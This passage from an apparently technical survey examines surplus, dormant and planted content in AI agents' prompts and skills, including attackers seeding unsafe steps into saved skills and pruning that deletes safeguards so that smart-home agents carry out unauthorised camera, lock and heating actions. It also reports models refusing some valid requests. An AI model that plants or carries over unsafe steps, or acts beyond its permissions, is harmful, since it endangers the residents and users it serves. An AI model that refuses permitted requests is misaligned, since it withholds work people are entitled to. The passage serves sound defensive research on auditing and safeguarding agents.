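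All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method produced unsafe skills, and 15 led to harm in the new session. A filter that checked skills when the agent wrote them and again when it retrieved them reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks.

The unsafe step in such a skill resembles a hitchhiker because it survives inside an otherwise useful procedure. But an attacker introduced it deliberately by writing tasks that called for it, and the agent saved it as part of a successful solution. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes planted text that agents copy into new skills, where it can remain after someone removes the original.

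### The missing evidence on true hitchhikers

To show that a hitchhiker made an agent unsafe, an experiment would need the evidence of harmful activation described earlier, plus proof that the line arrived with a useful change and did nothing for the score itself. The closest evidence meets only some of these requirements:

| Evidence | Did the content lack a benefit of its own? | Did harm follow? |
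|---|---|---|
| Surplus text in GEPA's prompts | Apparently, since removing it cost little or no reward | None reported |
| Jargon and framing left in GEPA's prompts | Unknown | Yes |
| Strategies in the coding agent's memory | Unknown for any single strategy | Yes |
| Overly broad skills in OpenClaw | No, they helped with authorised tasks | Yes |
| Unsafe steps in saved skills | No, attackers' tasks called for them | Yes |
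| The deadline rule in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository | No, a person wrote it on purpose | No, the agent only declined some tasks |

The jargon and framing lines are the best candidates for hitchhikers in the table. A researcher could test this by removing each line from the original prompt, leaving the main instruction in place, and checking whether the score fell.

The high rates of harm in the other studies can't replace this missing evidence. Biddulph and Carroll's optimizer kept instructions that exploited the score, and Mao and colleagues' attackers designed tasks to produce unsafe skills. Nothing similar makes hitchhikers likely to be harmful, although the score doesn't penalize those that are.

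## How can surplus and dormant content be found and removed?

Developers can look for surplus text by deleting a passage, rerunning the tests and checking whether the results change. This method misleads when two lines do the same job, and it can remove safeguards that the tests don't exercise. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, pruned the instructions of smart-home agents, keeping only what ordinary tasks seemed to need. The agents still completed those tasks, but the number of unauthorised actions rose from 38 to 265 in 432 attempts.

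### Why testing one line at a time misleads

Rules 2 and 3 in the refund prompt do the same job. Suppose 9 of the 20 test conversations tempt the assistant to promise a refund before looking up the order:

| Rules kept | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Both | 20 |
| Only rule 2 | 20 |
| Only rule 3 | 20 |
| Neither | 11 |

Ablating one line at a time covers only the first three rows, so a developer could delete both rules and fail nine tests.

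Testing all 15 pairs of the six rules would reveal the problem, but it would miss a case where three rules did the same job, because every pair of them would look removable too. Results for small groups don't settle the results for larger ones, so a complete audit has to try every combination. Each rule can be in or out, so *n* rules give 2ⁿ versions of the prompt, which is 64 for six rules and over a million for twenty. With 20 conversations run three times each, the 64 versions take 3,840 conversations, while the full prompt and six single deletions take 420. Chakrabarti bases his estimate of what an honest audit requires on the same count.

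Surplus can also be hidden in combinations of rules. Suppose one rule tells the assistant to convert dollars to cents, and another tells it to convert cents back to dollars before replying. Deleting either rule alone produces wrong amounts, but deleting both does no harm.

Another method is to make each successful deletion permanent before testing the next, which takes only *n* deletion tests per pass. After rule 2 is deleted, deleting rule 3 makes nine tests fail, so rule 3 stays. This method can't remove both duplicates, provided the tests detect the loss. However, the result depends on the order of deletion, and the two conversion rules would both remain. A comment that records why a rule exists can reveal such overlaps without any search.

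### How Cortex tests additions and removals

In *Cortex*, Giampieri (2026) describes a tool that tests changes to Claude Code's skills and rules. Claude Code loads rules automatically, usually when the agent reads a matching file, but the agent has to choose to open a skill.

Cortex adds text in four steps:

1. If something went from broken to working during a session, Cortex saves it as a task, with the broken code, the developer's request and a script that checks the fix. It also logs the developer's corrections.
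2. When the same correction has come up three times, or one problem explains at least two failing tasks, a model writes one new rule or skill to address it.
3. The agent attempts the related failing tasks twice with the new text and twice without it. Cortex drops the text if it brings no gain or the agent never used it.
4. The agent then attempts every saved task three times with the text and three times without it.

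Cortex runs each task three times with the text and three times without it. It keeps the text only if the total number of passes rises by at least two, no task loses more than one pass, and every task that passed all three times without the text also does so with it. One unlucky attempt can break either of the last two conditions, so Cortex repeats the affected tasks before rejecting text on those grounds alone.

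The sum includes only tasks where the text entered the agent's context. On the other tasks, the agent read the same words in both versions, so any difference in results is due to chance. Counting those differences could make a useless line look helpful.

Cortex tests removals the same way in reverse, by comparing the current scaffold with a version that lacks one item. It deletes the item only if removing it causes no measurable loss. If the agent never used the item during the test, Cortex labels it "unmeasured" and keeps it. Each deletion takes effect before the next test, which guards against deleting both copies of a duplicated item.

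### What Cortex added and removed

Giampieri built a small Python project for orders and invoices with four house rules. One required code to read the current time only through the project's clock module. A script played the developer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code and the new rules and skills. Cortex learned from 26 practice tasks in each of four independent runs, and Giampieri tested the resulting scaffolds on 30 new tasks.

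Of the new house-rule tasks, 23 were usable in all four runs. The agent passed 21.5% of its attempts at these without Cortex's additions and 76.5% with them. The 95% confidence interval for this 55-point gain runs from 34.1 to 74.1 points. On ordinary bugs, where there was no house rule to learn, the pass rate fell by only 0.8 points.

These results show that repeated testing can select useful text, but the tasks favoured Cortex because Giampieri had redesigned those the model could already solve, so that there was something to learn. On a real open-source project, the agent rarely needed correction and Cortex added nothing. The test attempts cost between $33 and $129 per run, even for small tasks.

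Passing the tests didn't guarantee that a rule would be useful later. In one run, Cortex kept two rules about money calculations that applied to only five named files. The rules loaded on the saved tasks but not in any of the 30 attempts at new money tasks, where the pass rate stayed at 26.7%.

Changing the model also turned useful text into surplus. Giampieri gave the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 the scaffold from the first run, which had gained 66.7 points with Haiku. The gain fell to 5.6 points, with an interval that included zero. Cortex then flagged two of the scaffold's four items as removable, although with Haiku, removing any of the four had reduced the number of passes by at least nine.

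The case for removing the money rule was strong because Sonnet passed every new money task without it. The other item, a checklist for adding export formats, still seemed to help by 11.1 points on new tasks, but the uncertainty range included a loss of the same size.

The removal tests also had a flaw. In 72 of 300 attempts, Sonnet read the text of a scaffold item in the project's version-control history. Reading a deleted rule this way could make it look removable even if it was necessary. But for the two flagged items, attempts that read the deleted text passed less often than the others (80% against 96%), so this probably doesn't explain the verdicts.

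Giampieri also tested removal by planting four items whose correct handling was known, and Cortex handled two as expected. It kept one useless skill, which the agent had never opened, because two tasks passed less often without it. That drop was probably due to chance, since two measurements of an identical scaffold differed by 3.3 points.

### Why the harmful rules got no verdict

In a separate test, Giampieri offered Cortex 20 useless suggestions, five harmful ones and four good ones. Cortex kept none of the useless or harmful suggestions. This isn't strong evidence that it can block bad text, because the agent never opened the useless suggestions, which were all skills, or the two harmful skills. Two of the four good suggestions also failed because the agent never opened them.

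The other three harmful suggestions were rules, and they did load. But Cortex first tests new text on tasks that the current scaffold has failed, because those are the tasks it might improve. Tasks that already fail can't reveal whether a rule breaks tasks that pass. One of these first-stage tests happened to include a task that passed without the rule, and the rule broke it. Cortex still reached no verdict, because its scoring script evaluates an addition only if at least one task has room to improve.

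The experiment therefore shows that Cortex rejects unused text, but not that it detects harmful text. Giampieri proposes testing harmful suggestions on tasks that pass without them. This would reveal rules that damage ordinary work, but it would miss a dormant rule unless one of the tasks triggered it.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose some content causes harm in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

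*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*.

| Rate to rule out | Tests needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even after 2,995 tests without a failure, a shop with 10,000 conversations a day could still make almost ten bad refunds daily.

The calculation also assumes that the tests contain the same mix of situations as real use. Running the refund assistant's 20 credit-card conversations 150 times each would produce 3,000 clean results but no information about gift cards.

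Choosing the right test cases helps far more than adding cases at random. Suppose 5% of customers pay by gift card, and rule 6 causes a bad refund in 20% of those conversations. The overall failure rate is 1%, so a tester needs 299 random conversations to be 95% sure of seeing a failure. If every test customer pays by gift card, the failure rate is 20% and 14 conversations are enough.

Rule 6 includes its condition, so a tester who reads it knows which case to add. Other conditions are harder to guess, such as the date on the computer's clock, which triggered the deadline rule.

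### When pruning removes a safeguard

On a test of ordinary performance, a rarely needed safeguard looks the same as a useless rule. ESPO favours the shorter of two tied prompts, so it would favour deleting the safeguard. Parsimony pressure in genetic programming would have the same effect.

Zhan and colleagues measured the danger of deleting clauses automatically, using 12 skills for tasks such as unlocking doors, streaming from cameras and setting the temperature of hot water. One skill required the agent to check that everyone on a shared room's list had consented to the camera within the past 90 days. The procedure tried deleting each clause, tested the result only on authorised requests, and kept the deletion if the completion rate changed by no more than 10 percentage points.

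Across four models, this removed between 94.5% and 97.9% of the clauses. In 31 of the 48 combinations of skill and model, nothing was left. The researchers then wrote three invalid versions of each request, changing one fact at a time. In the camera example, the same person might ask for the same video on the same phone, but without a resident's consent. Each model received 108 invalid requests, and the table shows how many led to an unauthorised action:

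| Model | Full skill | Pruned skill | Pruned, with safety conditions restored as text | Pruned, with safety conditions enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 108 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 2 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

This is direct evidence that deleting content can make an agent less safe without lowering its ordinary performance. Restoring the conditions as text was enough for two models, but Gemma still carried out about a quarter of the invalid requests.

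Code blocked all of them, but GPT-5.6 Sol then completed only 27 of 36 valid requests, compared with 34 using the full skill. The model refused the other nine before the check could run, so the code itself blocked no valid requests. Adding a short statement of responsibilities to the prompt raised the total to 31, just within the permitted loss.

Zhan and colleagues propose approving a deletion only if performance on valid requests stays within the chosen margin and no invalid request succeeds. The two requirements are separate because, if the scores were averaged, good performance on valid requests could offset unauthorised access. However, zero failures in 108 independent attempts would rule out only failure rates above about 2.7%, and these attempts were three repeats of 36 requests, so the bound would be weaker. All the devices except one camera were simulated.

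Cortex's policy of keeping unused text gives only partial protection against this kind of mistake. Cortex counts a rule as used once it loads, even if its condition is never met. Suppose a rule forbids sending gift-card refunds to bank accounts and loads during every refund task. If no test customer has a gift card, Cortex would count the rule as used, detect no harm from removing it, and delete it.

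### Other tools and their counterparts

Several other tools can find or contain bad content. Most resemble genetic programming methods, but only loosely, because those methods act on formulas and trees rather than instructions.

| Tool | What it helps with | Main gap | Closest counterpart in genetic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests with and without a part | Finding parts with no measurable benefit | Conditions missing from the tests | Lexicographic parsimony pressure |
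| Paired valid and invalid requests | Finding deleted safeguards | Safeguards nobody listed | None close |
| Regression checks | Blocking changes that break stored cases | Cases nobody stored | Scoring every child on all training cases |
| Records of origin | Showing which lines arrived together, and why | Whether a line has any effect | Tackett's log of when expressions appeared |
| Executable checks | Stopping a forbidden action as the agent attempts it | Situations the code doesn't cover | Protected division |
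| Review dates | Finding outdated rules | Rules whose purpose nobody remembers | Code editing at regular intervals |
| Audited growth of safety tools | Finding flaws before an agent reuses a tool | Flaws the auditor misses | Interval arithmetic |

### Regression checks

A regression check reruns cases that used to work. In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) keep such cases hidden from both the agent and the model that proposes changes. They accept an update only if it improves performance on the current task enough, produces valid output and breaks at most *b* stored cases.

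To test the effect of *b*, they had an agent learn four kinds of text task in sequence, with 80 stored cases from each earlier task. Forgetting is the average drop from an earlier task's best accuracy to its final accuracy:

| Stored cases an update may break | Final average accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22 |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00 |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45 |

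Forgetting rose steadily as the limit loosened. Some remained even under the strictest limit because the stored cases were only a sample. The differences in final accuracy are small and may be partly due to chance, but a zero limit can plausibly block good updates. If each of 80 stored cases has a 1% chance of failing by bad luck, a harmless update passes all of them only 45% of the time.

The optimizer RELAI-VCL, which *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) evaluates, rejects any change that improves results on new tasks by breaking behaviour that already worked. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports this kind of breakage. After five rounds of revision, agents failed some tasks they had previously solved, and one source of conflict was checks and reminders added for a particular set of tasks.

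A regression check limits damage but doesn't keep a prompt short, because a useless sentence can still be added if it breaks no stored case. It also can't correct a bad lesson that was already in the prompt when testing began. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) therefore proposes revising stored lessons when later feedback shows they were misleading.

### Origins, reviews and executable checks

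Records of where content came from help developers decide what to test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping an agent's raw records unchanged and labelling each memory derived from them with its source and the version of the extraction procedure. If that procedure is later found to be faulty, developers can rebuild the memories from the raw records. Developers can likewise use a revision history to identify suspected hitchhikers, such as rule 5 in the refund prompt, but they need an ablation to show whether these have any effect.

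Reviews can run on a schedule or in response to events. Giampieri intends Cortex's removal tests to run monthly and after every model change. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests reviewing CLAUDE.md when two instructions conflict, the project's structure changes or a developer has to correct the same rule twice. It also advises asking for a reason for every addition and removal. Age alone is a poor reason to delete a rule, since an instruction for a job done twice a year will look unused for months.

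The handbook recommends permission rules or hooks for requirements that must always hold, because Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md to the model as text and doesn't enforce it. Fu and colleagues argue for code more generally, because a program can run it, inspect the intermediate steps and verify the result. The refund software could refuse any payment that doesn't go back to the original payment method. A developer could test that check on every payment method, and pruning the prompt wouldn't remove it.

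The check must also be able to stop the action. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that prevents the rejected step from running.

Code can be too narrow or too strict. Protected division misses divisors close to zero, and a refund check could similarly miss a payment method that the shop adds later. In a stricter version of Zhan and colleagues' system, the code rejected eight valid requests because the models had filled in an optional setting that the permission didn't include.

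### Auditing new safety tools

Safety checks can accumulate flaws too, especially if an agent writes them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, present EVOLVE, a system that adds a new check when it meets a new risk:

1. A model identifies the risk and writes a small Python program to detect it.
2. A second step looks for a similar program in the library and merges the two if it finds one.
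3. The system runs the result in an isolated environment.
4. An auditing model looks for ten common types of security flaw. The program enters the library only if it passes, and the system tries to repair it if it fails.

On average, more than 20% of the newly written programs contained vulnerabilities. Auditing reduced the share of risky programs from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for financial tasks with GPT-4o. A language model also judged which programs were risky, so these figures could miss flaws that such models tend to overlook.

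Merging keeps the library from filling with near-duplicates. It also slightly improved EVOLVE's F1 score, which combines missed risks and false alarms, from 0.89 to 0.91. But merging can also carry useless code from one safety tool into another, and auditing for security flaws gives no reason to reject code that is merely useless.
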